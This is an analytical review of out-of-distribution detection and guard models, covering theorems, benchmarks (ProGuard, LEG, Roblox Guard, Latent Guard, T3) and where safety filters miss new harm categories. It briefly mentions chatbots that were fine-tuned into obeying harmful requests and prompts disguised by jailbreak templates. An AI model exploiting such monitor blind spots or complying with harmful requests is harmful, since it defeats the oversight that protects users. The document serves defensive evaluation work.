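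Smoothness can replace the gap because it makes the density of known inputs fall gradually to zero at the border, so few of them lie close to the new ones. Convexity alone doesn't have this effect. For example, known inputs might lie almost entirely on the rim of a disc, with very few inside. Straight lines between the training points then enclose much of the disc but almost none of the rim, so a detector that accepts only the enclosed area flags nearly every known input.

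Fang and colleagues also prove that, for the fully connected neural networks they study, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Posts of up to 280 characters technically qualify, but there are so many possible posts that the guarantee has little practical value. The researchers prove that, if there are only finitely many possible known distributions, detection is learnable when one rule can be nearly optimal both on the known inputs and on every kind of new input that might accompany them. They conclude that engineers should design different detectors for different settings rather than expect one to work everywhere.

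An engineer can also change the problem by giving the detector unlabelled data from the live system. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025), a thesis, describes SAL (Separate And Learn), which picks likely outliers out of the unlabelled data, then trains a classifier to distinguish them from labelled known inputs. The thesis proves bounds on the error of both steps. SAL could help a platform because its live posts include the first examples of a new harm, though the method still has to find them among ordinary posts.

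### Why better generative models offer no guarantee

An earlier paper, *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath, 2021), proves that no method can guarantee better-than-chance performance without assumptions about which new distributions matter. This is because, whatever scores a detector gives, the new data might consist entirely of inputs that it rates as highly familiar.

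Generative models tend to rate unfamiliar images as more likely than familiar ones. For example, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) report in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* that a model trained on pictures of clothing gave higher likelihoods to handwritten digits than to clothing. They found that such models learn how neighbouring pixels relate, which isn't specific to clothing.

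Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, offer another possible explanation, which is that the most probable inputs may differ from the typical ones. Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most probable single sequence is all heads, but it almost never occurs, and typical sequences contain about 900 heads. In the same way, an outlier could have a high likelihood without resembling the training data.

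Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath instead attribute the failures to models that estimate the probabilities badly. If they are right, a more accurate model might well assign digits a lower likelihood than clothing. The theorem would still apply to that model, and it also fits the calculation by Li and colleagues in which a badly wrong model beat a perfect one because its errors happened to suit the new data.

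### Shortcuts in labelled training data

The theorems about learnability concern what a detector can infer from known inputs in general. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) studies a more specific weakness of classifiers. It divides an input into invariant features, which determine the label, and environmental features, which only tend to occur with that label. In photographs of waterbirds, the beak is invariant and the water behind the bird is environmental.

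Their theorem assumes two classes, $y=1$ and $y=-1$, with normally distributed features. Training in several environments doesn't necessarily remove the shortcut. If the environmental features have at least as many dimensions as there are environments, and the environments' average features are linearly independent, some combination of these features deserves the same weight in all of them. Write $s$ for the value of that combination and $\beta$ for a positive constant. For a new input with no evidence about the label in its invariant features, the classifier reports

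$$p(y=1) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-2\beta s-\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}\big)},$$

where $\eta$ is the share of class 1 in the training data. With equal classes and $\beta=1$, an input with $s=0$ gets a probability of 0.5, but one with $s=2.3$ gets 0.99. An input of this kind exists for every level of confidence strictly between 0 and 1. In moderation, a recruitment post for money launderers could get a confident "allowed" because it has the formal layout of the honest advertisements in the training data.

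Ming and colleagues also tested the effect on a network that distinguished waterbirds from landbirds. They used a detector based on the network's outputs, with a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, and tested it on new images of land and water scenes. The detector accepted 59.9% of the new scenes as familiar when backgrounds carried no information about the type of bird, and 74.4% when 90% of birds appeared against their usual background. Results varied by about 12 percentage points between runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

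The theorem proves that high-confidence failures exist, but not that they are common. In a version where 70% of backgrounds matched, a Mahalanobis detector accepted 69.4% of the land and water scenes but only 0.8% of the unrelated images. One detector did much better on coloured digits, accepting only 4.3% of the new images that shared the misleading feature.

### The label blindness theorem

Labelling data is expensive, so some engineers train detectors without labels. In *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, Yang, Yu and Desell (2025) prove that this must fail under certain conditions, and they call the failure label blindness.

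A network trained without labels still needs a task to learn from, so engineers give it a surrogate one, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated or filling in missing parts. They hope the network will learn useful features in the process.

The proof measures information in bits. The entropy $H(a)$ is the uncertainty about $a$, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The mutual information $I(a;b)$ is the amount by which knowing $b$ reduces that uncertainty. A representation $z$ of an input $x$ is sufficient for the surrogate task $y_s$ if it keeps everything in $x$ that helps with the task. A minimal sufficient representation keeps nothing else. The theorem assumes that training finds such a representation by minimising

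$$\mathcal{L} = I(x;z) - \beta\,I(z;y_s).$$

The first term penalises the information the network keeps. The second term rewards information about the task, with a weight $\beta$ that is unrelated to the constant in the previous theorem.

Imagine posts with just two features: topic, which is jobs or housing, and intent, which is honest or fraudulent. Each value is equally common and the features are independent. The surrogate task is to predict which section of the website a post came from, which depends only on topic. With $\beta=2$, the options are:

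| What the network keeps | Information kept, $I(x;z)$ | Information about the task, $I(z;y_s)$ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| Topic | 1 bit | 1 bit | −1 |
| Intent | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 |
| Topic and intent | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 |

Keeping only the topic gives the lowest loss, because information about intent adds to the loss without helping with the task. The general proof works the same way. All sufficient representations contain the same amount of information about the task, so any difference in their losses comes from how much other information they keep. The minimal one therefore contains no information about any feature that is independent of the task.

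Training only on honest posts does not avoid this problem if intent is independent of topic. Yang, Yu and Desell show that selecting posts by intent then provides no information about topic. Intent is still useless for the network's task, so the network represents a fraudulent job advertisement exactly as it represents an honest one. A Mahalanobis distance computed from that representation is the same for both, so AUROC is 0.5.

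The proof also applies to networks trained with labels. If a moderation classifier is trained to separate spam from other posts, a minimal network would discard any information independent of that task. Labels help only when they relate to the difference the detector must later find, and a new harm category may differ from permitted posts in a way that none of the old labels required the network to learn.

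### How much error missing information forces

Features in real data are rarely completely independent, so a representation will often contain a little information about the new harm. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits what a detector can do with it. For a label $y$ with $K$ possible values and a prediction based on $z$ that is wrong with probability $e$,

$$H_b(e) + e\log_2(K-1) \ge H(y) - I(z;y),$$

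where $H_b(e) = -e\log_2 e-(1-e)\log_2(1-e)$. For a yes/no label, $K=2$ and the second term is zero. If both answers are equally common, $H(y)=1$ and the inequality becomes $H_b(e)\ge 1-I(z;y)$.

With no information, $H_b(e)$ must be 1, so the error is 50%. With 0.1 bit, $H_b(e)$ must be at least 0.9. Since $H_b(0.316)\approx 0.9$, the error is at least about 32%. With half a bit, the error is at least about 11%. An actual detector may do worse than these minimums.

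When the new harm is rare, the minimum error is much lower, because a detector that never flags anything is almost always right. A low overall error is therefore weak evidence that a detector has the information it needs.

### The Adjacent OOD benchmark

Ordinary benchmarks often hide label blindness because a detector can tell known and new images apart by their source. Rozumnyi and colleagues warn that this may happen even with NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, which take their new images from outside the process that produced ImageNet.

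The Adjacent OOD benchmark removes most of that help by splitting one dataset. Yang, Yu and Desell randomly assigned 25% of its classes to the new set, trained all but one of the systems on the rest, and repeated the experiment with three different splits. For instance, a detector might learn from happy, sad and neutral faces and then have to recognise an angry face as new. The same person could appear in both sets. They argue that similar overlap is hard to rule out in practice because a dataset can't include what doesn't exist yet, such as future diseases.

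They used pictures of seven facial expressions, 196 models of car and 101 kinds of food. Where they tried more than one score with a method, the table gives the range of AUROCs:

| Method | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained with labels, maximum softmax probability | 0.708 | 0.692 | 0.788 |
| SimCLR (matches altered copies of an image) | 0.520–0.550 | 0.525–0.527 | 0.611–0.644 |
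| Rotation prediction | 0.461–0.466 | 0.507–0.511 | 0.497–0.507 |
| Diffusion model that fills in missing parts | 0.547–0.553 | 0.516–0.538 | 0.525–0.529 |
| CLIPN (matches images with text) | 0.442–0.587 | 0.650–0.811 | 0.709–0.849 |

Most methods that learned without labels were close to chance. One of them, SimCLR, got 0.525 for unseen car models using one of its scores, but 0.981 using the same score when the new images came from CIFAR-10. A buyer who saw only the second result would not know how badly the detector did on new cars.

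CLIPN did well on cars and food but not on faces. Its developers, not Yang, Yu and Desell, had trained it on captioned images. Many captions named the same car models and dishes, but captions containing "angry" often accompanied pictures with no human face, such as a picture of a fist. CLIPN's success therefore depended partly on earlier exposure to the right names, much as in the experiment where Rozumnyi and colleagues supplied the names of the new classes.

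Labels didn't fully solve the problem either. The classifier trained with labels was the most consistent method, but its score on cars means that, given a known car and a new one, it would rank them the wrong way round about three times in ten.

### Do real systems meet the assumptions?

The label blindness theorem assumes that a network discards everything its task doesn't need. Yang, Yu and Desell support this assumption by citing a 2017 paper by Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby, but their own results suggest that real networks keep more. On CIFAR-10, whose classes look quite different, SimCLR scored 0.776 in the Adjacent test, compared with 0.853 for the labelled classifier. SimCLR's training evidently preserved some useful differences between classes.

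A detector that scores near chance doesn't prove that the network discarded the information, because the detector may fail to use it. In Balachandran's experiment with online discussions, a classifier with access to the labels recognised the missing group far better than the detectors did. Better detectors could help in such cases, but not under strict label blindness, where even that classifier would fail.

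The proof also has a gap when it moves from the training data to new classes. If a network trains only on honest posts, intent never varies, so a network that would react to fraud has the same training loss as one that would ignore it. Training therefore doesn't favor representing fraud separately, but the network could still do so by chance. This makes the theorem more convincing as a reason not to promise that detection will work than as proof that it must fail.

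The learnability theorems are limited in a different way, because they require one algorithm to work in every situation in a set. A single bad situation is enough to make detection unlearnable. Garov and Chaudhuri note that detectors work reasonably well in practice, and suggest that real data and benchmarks may have helpful properties that the worst cases lack. Yang, Yu and Desell also accept that unlabelled detectors can be useful when overlap is unlikely or its consequences are acceptable. For example, if a medical system only needs to detect that someone is ill, treating a new disease as a familiar one may do no harm.

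Moderation offers less reason for such optimism because users can choose what to post after seeing which posts get through. A fraudster who learns that honest-looking advertisements get through has an incentive to write more of them, which narrows the gap that the successful detection algorithms need.

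## Guard models tested on harm categories missing from their training or taxonomy

The proofs leave open how often real guard models miss a whole category of harm. Researchers have tested this by taking a category away from a guard model and then giving the model items from that category. Their results appear to conflict, partly because they measure different things. Suppose a guard model's taxonomy covers only hate speech and violence, and a user asks a chatbot to write a job advertisement that will recruit money launderers. A tester could check:

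- whether the model flags the request as unsafe
- whether it recognises that neither listed category fits
- whether it can name the missing category

Only the first check shows whether the request gets through. A model that mislabels the request as "violence" still blocks it. The other two checks matter to the people who run the system, because a growing number of items marked "none of these" could be their first sign of a new harm. They would miss that sign if the model labeled those items "violence".

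Some testers withhold a harm category by deleting it from the list in the model's instructions, while others remove its examples from the training data. A new harm would be missing from both, so deleting the category only from the instructions is a weaker test of novelty. A model trained on thousands of fraud examples may well flag fraud even when its instructions don't list it.

Most of these papers report F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

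$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

A model with 90% precision and 50% recall has an F1 of about 64 on a scale from 0 to 100.

### Deleting half of the list

Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the second and third abilities in *ProGuard*. They trained a guard model of the same name, which handles text and images, on about 87,000 examples. During training, they randomly deleted categories from the list in the model's instructions. If the correct category was still listed, the model had to choose it. If not, the model had to report that none fitted and suggest a name for a new one. The model earned no category reward if it misjudged whether the correct category was listed. A correct judgment earned half the reward, and choosing the correct category or suggesting a good name earned up to the other half.

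For the test, they deleted a random half of the categories from each of five taxonomies and gave the models unsafe items from seven test sets. Three of these sets share ProGuard's own taxonomy. These are the F1 scores for deciding whether any remaining category fitted, with averages calculated from the published figures:

| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-3B | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
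| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 31.8 | 35.7 | 55.4 | 63.6 |
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 27.5 | 33.9 | 39.2 | 67.9 |
| ProGuard's own text | 17.1 | 31.7 | 48.3 | 56.9 |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 43.2 | 51.1 | 45.9 | 63.1 |
| ProGuard's own text with images | 30.4 | 43.0 | 50.2 | 60.3 |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 19.4 | 57.1 | 53.2 | 66.9 |
| ProGuard's own images | 15.0 | 48.4 | 53.6 | 57.6 |
| Average | 26.4 | 43.0 | 49.4 | 62.3 |

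The two general models tended to force items into the categories that were left. Both have newer successors, which may do better.

According to the paper's abstract, ProGuard improves detection of unlisted risks by 52.6%, but the abstract doesn't name the baseline. The averages give a relative improvement of 45% over GPT-4o-mini and 136% over Gemini 2.5 Flash, neither of which matches that figure. In absolute terms, ProGuard-7B leads GPT-4o-mini by about 19 points.

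A score of 62.3 suggests that even ProGuard is far from reliable at this task, because a model that gave the same answer every time could score higher. If half of the unsafe items belong to deleted categories and F1 treats those items as the positive class, a model that always answered "nothing fits" would have 50% precision and 100% recall, which gives an F1 of 66.7. This comparison is rough because the actual share of such items depends on which categories the random draw removed.

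Naming the deleted category was harder still. Yu and colleagues used software to score each suggested name from 0 to 100 by comparing it with synonyms for that category. ProGuard-7B averaged 21.4, Gemini 2.5 Flash 13.0 and GPT-4o-mini 1.5. Here the abstract's claim of a 64.8% improvement does match the comparison with Gemini. The scoring seems reasonable, since human experts agreed with the software's choice between two names more than 80% of the time.

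This experiment doesn't show how many harmful items would get through, because every item was unsafe and the models only had to decide where it fit in the taxonomy. The deleted harms also weren't new to ProGuard, which had trained on examples of them, including fraud and weapons, and on the same task. Three of the four outside test sets came from collections that supplied some of its training data. However, ProGuard-7B got its highest score on the fourth, OpenAI Moderation, so familiarity with the collections can't explain the whole result.

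### A guard model trained on four categories

Google's guard model ShieldGemma was trained on four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. In *RSafe*, Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2025) gave it a question from someone who wanted to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge to avoid paying rent. The test set labels this question as criminal planning, but ShieldGemma classified it as safe. The example is consistent with the idea that guard models miss harms outside their taxonomy, but one fairly mild item can't show that ShieldGemma misses the category as a whole.

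Their larger comparison used WildGuardTest, a set of harmful and harmless chatbot prompts that their own model, RSafe, had not trained on. RSafe reasons step by step about a list of safety policies before giving a verdict. The F1 scores were:

| Model | Plain prompts | Disguised prompts | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 59.5 | 31.4 | 48.2 |
| Llama Guard 8B | 87.2 | 60.9 | 77.2 |
| RSafe | 84.5 | 66.8 | 77.2 |
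| RSafe, given the test set's taxonomy | 89.9 | 71.7 | 82.3 |

With its usual policies, RSafe only tied with Llama Guard, a guard model from Meta, doing better on disguised prompts and worse on plain ones. Adding the test set's taxonomy to RSafe's instructions raised its score by about five points without retraining. This is useful when an operator can describe a new harm but has few examples of it. However, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that users who can't identify the right categories won't get the full benefit. Rozumnyi and colleagues saw a similar dependence in image models, which recognised most new classes only when given their names.

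WildGuardTest mixes new harms with familiar ones such as violence, so it doesn't isolate missing categories either. A model can lose points because of an unfamiliar category, an unfamiliar way of disguising harmful content, or a badly chosen threshold.

### Removing topics from the training data

The most direct evidence that guard models can generalise comes from a much smaller one. Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, trained a model called LEG to label prompts safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify the label. LEG has no list of categories, so their experiment tests whether it flags a missing harm at all. They chose four risk topics at random from WildGuardMix, the collection that includes WildGuardTest, removed all the training examples about those topics and trained the model again. The F1 scores on each topic were:

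| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3 | 62.2 |
| False information and disinformation campaigns | 98.9 | 98.9 |
| Fraud and help with illegal activities | 89.9 | 88.9 |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7 | 100.0 |

The removal made almost no difference for three topics, which shows that a guard model can recognise some harms missing from its training data. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learns general signs of unsafe behaviour rather than memorising words tied to each topic.

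Copyright is the exception. The paper calls its F1 score of 62.2 "still reasonable", but that may be generous. If the test items for each topic are all unsafe, precision is 100% because there can be no false alarms. An F1 of 62.2 would then mean that the retrained model caught about 45% of the copyright violations, compared with about 77% before the removal.

A likely reason is that harmful intent is less clear in copyright requests. A request for help hurting someone often includes words that appear in other unsafe prompts, while a request for the full text of a novel may look like any other question about books. Whether that request is a violation depends on who owns the text.

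### Why topics from the same collection are an easy test

Removing a topic from the training data doesn't remove everything that could help a model recognise it. When Islam and Surdeanu removed WildGuardMix's disinformation topic, a separate topic on misinformation that causes material harm stayed in, so LEG still learned from closely related prompts. None of the remaining topics is so obviously related to copyright.

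Items in one collection may also share a style. For example, 80% of the unsafe prompts in a collection, whatever their topic, might start with a long fictional scenario, compared with 10% of the safe prompts. A model that flags every long scenario would catch 80% of the unsafe prompts on a topic removed from its training, without having learned anything about harm. It would do much worse when real users ask for the same thing in one short sentence.

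This is almost the reverse of what happened to the image detectors in the Adjacent OOD benchmark. Splitting one dataset made their task harder because they could no longer use differences between sources to spot new images. A guard model has to separate unsafe items from safe ones, and splitting one collection leaves any stylistic difference between the two in place.

LEG's results suggest that a guard model can perform much worse on collections it wasn't trained on. A LEG model of the same size, trained on all of WildGuardMix, had an F1 of 86.9 on that collection's test set, 82.1 on Aegis 2.0 and 55.3 on ToxicChat, which contains prompts from real chatbot users. ToxicChat is hard because fewer than 7% of its prompts are unsafe, so false alarms pull precision down. Even a LEG model trained on ToxicChat scored only 68.7 on it, so the change of collection may account for about 13 points of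 the drop.

Separate datasets aren't always independent either. Islam and Surdeanu compared the words in each test prompt with those in the training prompts, ignoring very common words. About 10% of Aegis 2.0's test prompts had at least 90% word overlap with a training prompt in WildGuardMix. LEG's good score on Aegis 2.0 could therefore be partly due to near-duplicates.

A stronger test would remove a category from training, then test the model on items from a different source, including closely matched harmless requests. If the model flagged requests to copy a copyrighted novel but not similar requests to copy one in the public domain, shared style could not explain the result.

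### Roblox Guard on unfamiliar datasets

The gaming platform Roblox has published more evidence about unfamiliar collections. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, trained Roblox Guard 1.0 on about 384,000 examples. Some came from three public collections and the rest from language models. The guard model receives a taxonomy with each item, so operators can change the list without retraining it. On five collections that did not supply training data, it compared with six other models as follows:

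| Collection | Roblox Guard F1 | Best F1 among the other six | Roblox Guard's rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 79.1 | 75.7 | 1st |
| SafeRLHF | 69.9 | 68.7 | 1st |
| HarmBench | 85.7 | 86.4 | 3rd |
| XSTest | 86.4 | 94.9 | 6th |
| OpenAI Moderation | 70.3 | 82.1 | 7th |

These respectable results show that a guard model can work on datasets it wasn't trained on. But a new dataset can still consist largely of harms the model saw in training. The OpenAI Moderation dataset, for example, covers hate, violence, harassment and sexual content, which are standard categories in guard models' training data.

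Nandwana and colleagues also built a test from Roblox's rules, which prohibit things that general taxonomies often leave out, such as asking for donations or directing users to other platforms. On this test, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 3.5, WildGuard 15.1, ShieldGemma 55.5 and GPT-4o 66.3. Roblox Guard scored 79.6. The other models' low scores don't all reflect dangerous blind spots, because Roblox restricts profanity, religious content and talk about political figures, which a guard model built for adults may be right to allow. But a platform that bought one of these models and assumed it covered the platform's own rules would have a serious problem.

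Roblox Guard had an advantage here because Nandwana and colleagues had given a language model the company's policy document, which defines every category, and used it to write prompts for the training data. When they trained a version without any of the synthetic examples, its F1 fell from 79.6 to 20.3 on the Roblox test and from 70.3 to 49.2 on OpenAI Moderation. That version received the taxonomy at test time, so the list alone didn't make up for the missing examples. It had also trained on 45% less data, which could account for some of the drop. The full model's result shows that an operator can teach a guard model new rules by generating examples from a written policy, but it is weak evidence about how the model would handle harms that nobody has written down.

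Scores from different papers are also hard to compare. On WildGuard's test prompts, Zheng and colleagues report an F1 of 48.2 for ShieldGemma, Yu and colleagues report 68.1, and Nandwana and colleagues report 88.1. They may have used different versions of the model, instructions, thresholds or ways of calculating F1, so a buyer should ask for a test with the exact settings that the operator will use.

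### Familiar harms in specialist language

A guard model can also miss a harm whose category is in its taxonomy if the vocabulary is unfamiliar. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to hide high "haircuts" in asset valuations. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants to make assets look safer than they are. A general guard model may miss the deception because it doesn't recognize the word's financial meaning.

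Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, and used a language model to write harmful and harmless prompts about them. Experts in these fields labelled a test set of 2,275 examples. The resulting guard model, ExpGuard, beat WildGuard by up to 8.9% on prompts and 15.3% on responses. They report that it also stayed competitive on eight general benchmarks, so the specialist training doesn't seem to have weakened it much elsewhere.

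The improvement may be smaller in practice. ExpGuard's training and test examples come from the same dataset, so it had probably seen more prompts of this style than WildGuard had. The language model also wrote the harmful prompts around possible risks but derived the harmless ones from encyclopedia articles, so some differences in wording may have nothing to do with harm.

The dataset's labelling also makes it less useful for finding new categories. Three language models assigned each item to one of 13 harm categories or marked it harmless, and Choi and colleagues kept the item only if at least two models chose the same label. They therefore discarded items that all three models labelled harmful but put in three different categories. Yu and colleagues used a similar majority vote for ProGuard and discarded about 7% of items. This filtering makes labels cleaner, but it may also remove early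 examples of a new category, which models might agree are harmful but classify differently.

### Repair with a small number of examples

Once an operator finds a missed category, it may have only a few dozen examples. A method called Latent Guard might make use of them because it requires no separate guard model and little data. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compute it from the internal features of the chatbot itself. They take 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests and average the features of each group at every layer of the network. A new request $x$ gets the score

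$$\Delta(x)=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\Big[\cos\big(h_l(x),\mu_l^{\text{harmful}}\big)-\cos\big(h_l(x),\mu_l^{\text{harmless}}\big)\Big],$$

where $h_l(x)$ is the request's feature vector at layer $l$, the two $\mu_l$ are the group averages and $L$ is the number of layers. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. If a request's average similarity is 0.7 to the harmful group and 0.6 to the harmless group, the score is 0.1. Latent Guard flags any request with a positive score.

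Latent Guard was often better than Llama Guard 3 at catching harmful requests that had got past a chatbot's own refusals. Among those disguised with persuasive arguments, Latent Guard caught between 42% and 75%, depending on the chatbot, while Llama Guard 3 caught between 0% and 18%. But for one chatbot, Latent Guard caught 53.5% of requests hidden in standard jailbreak templates (ready-made texts designed to defeat refusals), while Llama Guard 3 caught 91.4%. These comparisons varied the disguise but did not withhold a harm category.

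Adding examples of a missed category to the harmful average would be quick. Adding 50 to the original 100 would make the new category a third of the average. Zhao and colleagues found that the direction separating harmful from harmless requests differs between risk categories, so a separate average for the new category might work better.

This repair is still a proposal, however. In their experiment with 50 to 400 examples, they attacked chatbots by training them on harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The chatbots began to obey other harmful requests, but the harmfulness scores of those requests barely changed. That is good evidence that Latent Guard can survive this kind of tampering, but not that 50 examples would fix a blind spot. An operator who tried the repair would need to test it on examples from another source, because Lee and Kang found that detectors fitted to known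 examples mostly learned to recognise the collection those examples came from.

### When whole categories escape

A guard model seems most likely to flag a missing category when the text shows harmful intent and resembles harms that remain in the training data. That would explain why LEG still caught violence and fraud. A guard model is more likely to miss a category when the harm depends on something outside the text, such as who owns a book, what a platform prohibits or what a technical term means in finance. Written rules and generated examples can close many of these gaps, but someone has to notice them first.

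Most of this evidence comes from chatbot conversations, where users often have to reveal what they want. For example, someone who asks a chatbot for an advertisement to recruit money launderers has stated the purpose, but the advertisement itself doesn't have to mention it. Guard models may therefore do worse on social media posts than these experiments suggest.

The removed categories were also well-known harms. Several of these guard models are built on large language models that were probably trained on text about fraud and copyright before any safety training began. Removing such a topic from the safety data doesn't erase that earlier knowledge, but a model won't have the same knowledge of a scheme that criminals invent next year. None of these experiments removed a harm from both the training data and the taxonomy, then tested the model on that harm with items from a new source and matched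 harmless controls.

Overall scores can't show whether a guard model detects a particular category of harm, because the category may be too small to affect them much. The Roblox test has 892 violations of 22 types, but eight types have fewer than ten examples each and only 33 in total. A guard model could miss all 33 and lose less than four percentage points of overall recall.

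## Two attempts to use novelty detection as a safety filter

In February 2026, Ganguly and colleagues released T3, a safety filter named after their paper, *Trust The Typical*. It learns only from safe text and flags whatever differs from it. They argue that safety should come from "deeply understanding what is safe" rather than from listing harms. In May 2026, Feng and colleagues made the more modest proposal of adding OOD detectors to an ordinary guard model. They built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to measure how many more unfamiliar failures the combination would catch.

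### How T3 scores a prompt

T3 starts with about 40,000 safe prompts from public collections of instructions for chatbots, and no harmful examples. Three text encoders each turn every prompt into a vector, placing prompts with similar meanings close together. T3 then measures where a new prompt's vectors lie relative to those of the safe prompts.

The measures rely on neighbourhoods. A safe prompt's neighbourhood is a ball that reaches as far as its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other safe prompts. A new prompt's neighbourhood reaches as far as its $k$th nearest neighbour among the other new prompts in the same batch. For each encoder, T3 records four things:

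| Name in the paper | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Precision | Whether the new prompt lies in the neighbourhood of at least one safe prompt |
| Density | How many safe prompts' neighbourhoods contain the new prompt, scaled by $k$ and the number of safe prompts |
| Recall | The share of safe prompts that lie in the new prompt's neighbourhood |
| Coverage | Whether any safe prompt lies in the new prompt's neighbourhood |

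("Recall" here does not mean the share of harmful items that a system flags.) Three encoders and four measures give twelve numbers per prompt. A density model learns which combinations of these numbers are normal for safe prompts, and T3 flags prompts whose combinations are unusual. Ganguly and colleagues tried two such models, a mixture of Gaussian distributions and a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the safe data.

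Two of the measures, recall and coverage, depend on which other prompts are in the batch. Suppose an offensive tweet's nearest safe prompt is at a distance of 1.0. In a batch with thousands of other offensive tweets, its fifth nearest neighbour might be only 0.3 away. With $k=5$, its neighbourhood extends only that far and contains no safe prompts, so T3 treats it as unusual. If the tweet is the only offensive one in a batch of ordinary prompts, its fifth nearest neighbour might be 1.1 away. Its neighbourhood then includes the safe prompt, and its coverage looks normal.

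This matters because T3 gets much of its accuracy from these two measures. When Ganguly and colleagues removed them, FPR@95 on four benchmarks rose from 0.1–1.6% to 21–35%. Their slides show the measures being computed on a mixture of test data, and each benchmark contributes up to 10,000 harmful items. On a live platform, the first posts of a new harm would arrive a few at a time among ordinary ones, so T3 would probably do worse. An experiment with batches of 32 requests found that T3 was fast but did not measure its accuracy.

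The use of whole batches also explains why T3's theory doesn't contradict the impossibility proofs. Those proofs concern detectors that learn only from known inputs, whereas Ganguly and colleagues assume a large sample of new prompts. They prove that average coverage is lower when these prompts follow a different distribution than when they follow the safe one. Because this result concerns averages, it doesn't guarantee that T3 will classify any particular prompt correctly.

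### The headline results

Ganguly and colleagues compared T3 with guard models, commercial services and older OOD detectors. They report these FPR@95 figures for offensive and hateful text, using the SVM version of T3:

| Benchmark | T3 | DuoGuard (guard model) | Best existing tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 17.2% | 67.4% | 14.1% (Perspective API) |
| Davidson | 3.5% | 61.7% | 10.7% (Perspective API) |
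| HASOC | 18.6% | 82.3% | 40.6% (Perspective API) |
| HatEval | 4.1% | 81.2% | 25.9% (PolyGuard) |
| OffensEval | 2.0% | 75.2% | 51.7% (Perspective API) |
| RealToxicityPrompts | 16.7% | 91.1% | 51.1% (Perspective API) |

By their definition, these figures are the shares of safe prompts that each tool wrongly flags. They call DuoGuard's 75.2% on OffensEval the best baseline and claim a 37-fold improvement. But their table gives a much lower figure for Perspective API, a commercial service that scores toxicity, so the improvement over the best existing tool is about 26-fold. On Civil Comments, Perspective API beat T3.

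The comparison also disadvantages guard models that give only a verdict. Llama Guard 3's figure was 100% on all of these benchmarks because its verdicts allow only two or three possible scores, which leaves little room to choose a threshold. When Ganguly and colleagues used the probabilities behind those verdicts, its figure on OffensEval fell to 70.0%.

T3 performed worse on collections of harmful requests to chatbots. The Gaussian version had an FPR@95 of 15.8% on AdvBench, far better than any existing tool in the comparison, but 78.5% on BeaverTails and 81.4% on XSTest. On XSTest, the Gaussian version had an AUROC of 0.68 and the SVM version had 0.58, compared with 0.84 for DuoGuard. Ganguly and colleagues acknowledge that subtle attacks remain difficult.

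The choice of encoder also matters. The T3 paper describes the method as strong across different encoders, but with larger encoders, the SVM version's FPR@95 on OffensEval rose from 2.0% to about 40%. That was still lower than Perspective API's figure, but an operator who upgraded the encoder couldn't count on getting 2.0%.

### What the 2.0% probably counts

These percentages also may not measure the error that the paper says they do. T3's FPR@95 is 22.17% on the OR-Bench test, which has 1,500 safe prompts that sound alarming and 600 harmful prompts that a chatbot should refuse. No whole number out of 1,500 gives 22.17%, but 133 out of 600 does. Another test has 250 safe prompts and 46 harmful ones, and its figure of 4.35% matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250.

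The F1 scores on OR-Bench support the same conclusion. Several weak detectors have an F1 of 83.33 out of 100. If safe prompts were the positive class, a detector that accepted every prompt as safe would get exactly this score, because its precision would be 1,500 out of 2,100 and its recall 100%.

The software therefore seems to have set the threshold to accept 95% of safe prompts and then counted the harmful ones that got through. If it did the same on OffensEval, T3 missed 2.0% of the offensive posts while flagging 5% of safe prompts. That would still be a strong result, but the imaginary platform with 10 million posts would have about 500,000 false flags instead of nearly 200,000. The published figures for OffensEval don't show whether the 2.0% refers to missed offensive posts or false flags.

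### Harm or source?

The figures don't establish that T3 detects harm, whichever error they count. In the main tests, the harmful items come from each benchmark, while the safe items come from the collections that Ganguly and colleagues used to build T3. OffensEval consists of tweets, for example, and the safe items are mostly instructions for a chatbot, so a filter could tell them apart without detecting offensiveness.

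Suppose a filter flags every tweet and accepts every instruction. Its AUROC is 1 if the test compares offensive tweets with harmless instructions, but 0.5 if the test compares offensive tweets with harmless tweets. If a social media company bought the filter because of the first result, the filter would flag every post, including the harmless ones.

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to reduce the same problem with images. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) argues more broadly that engineers should judge a monitor by whether it catches a model's incorrect predictions, not by whether it identifies unfamiliar inputs. By the same reasoning, a safety filter should separate harmful text from harmless text, regardless of its source.

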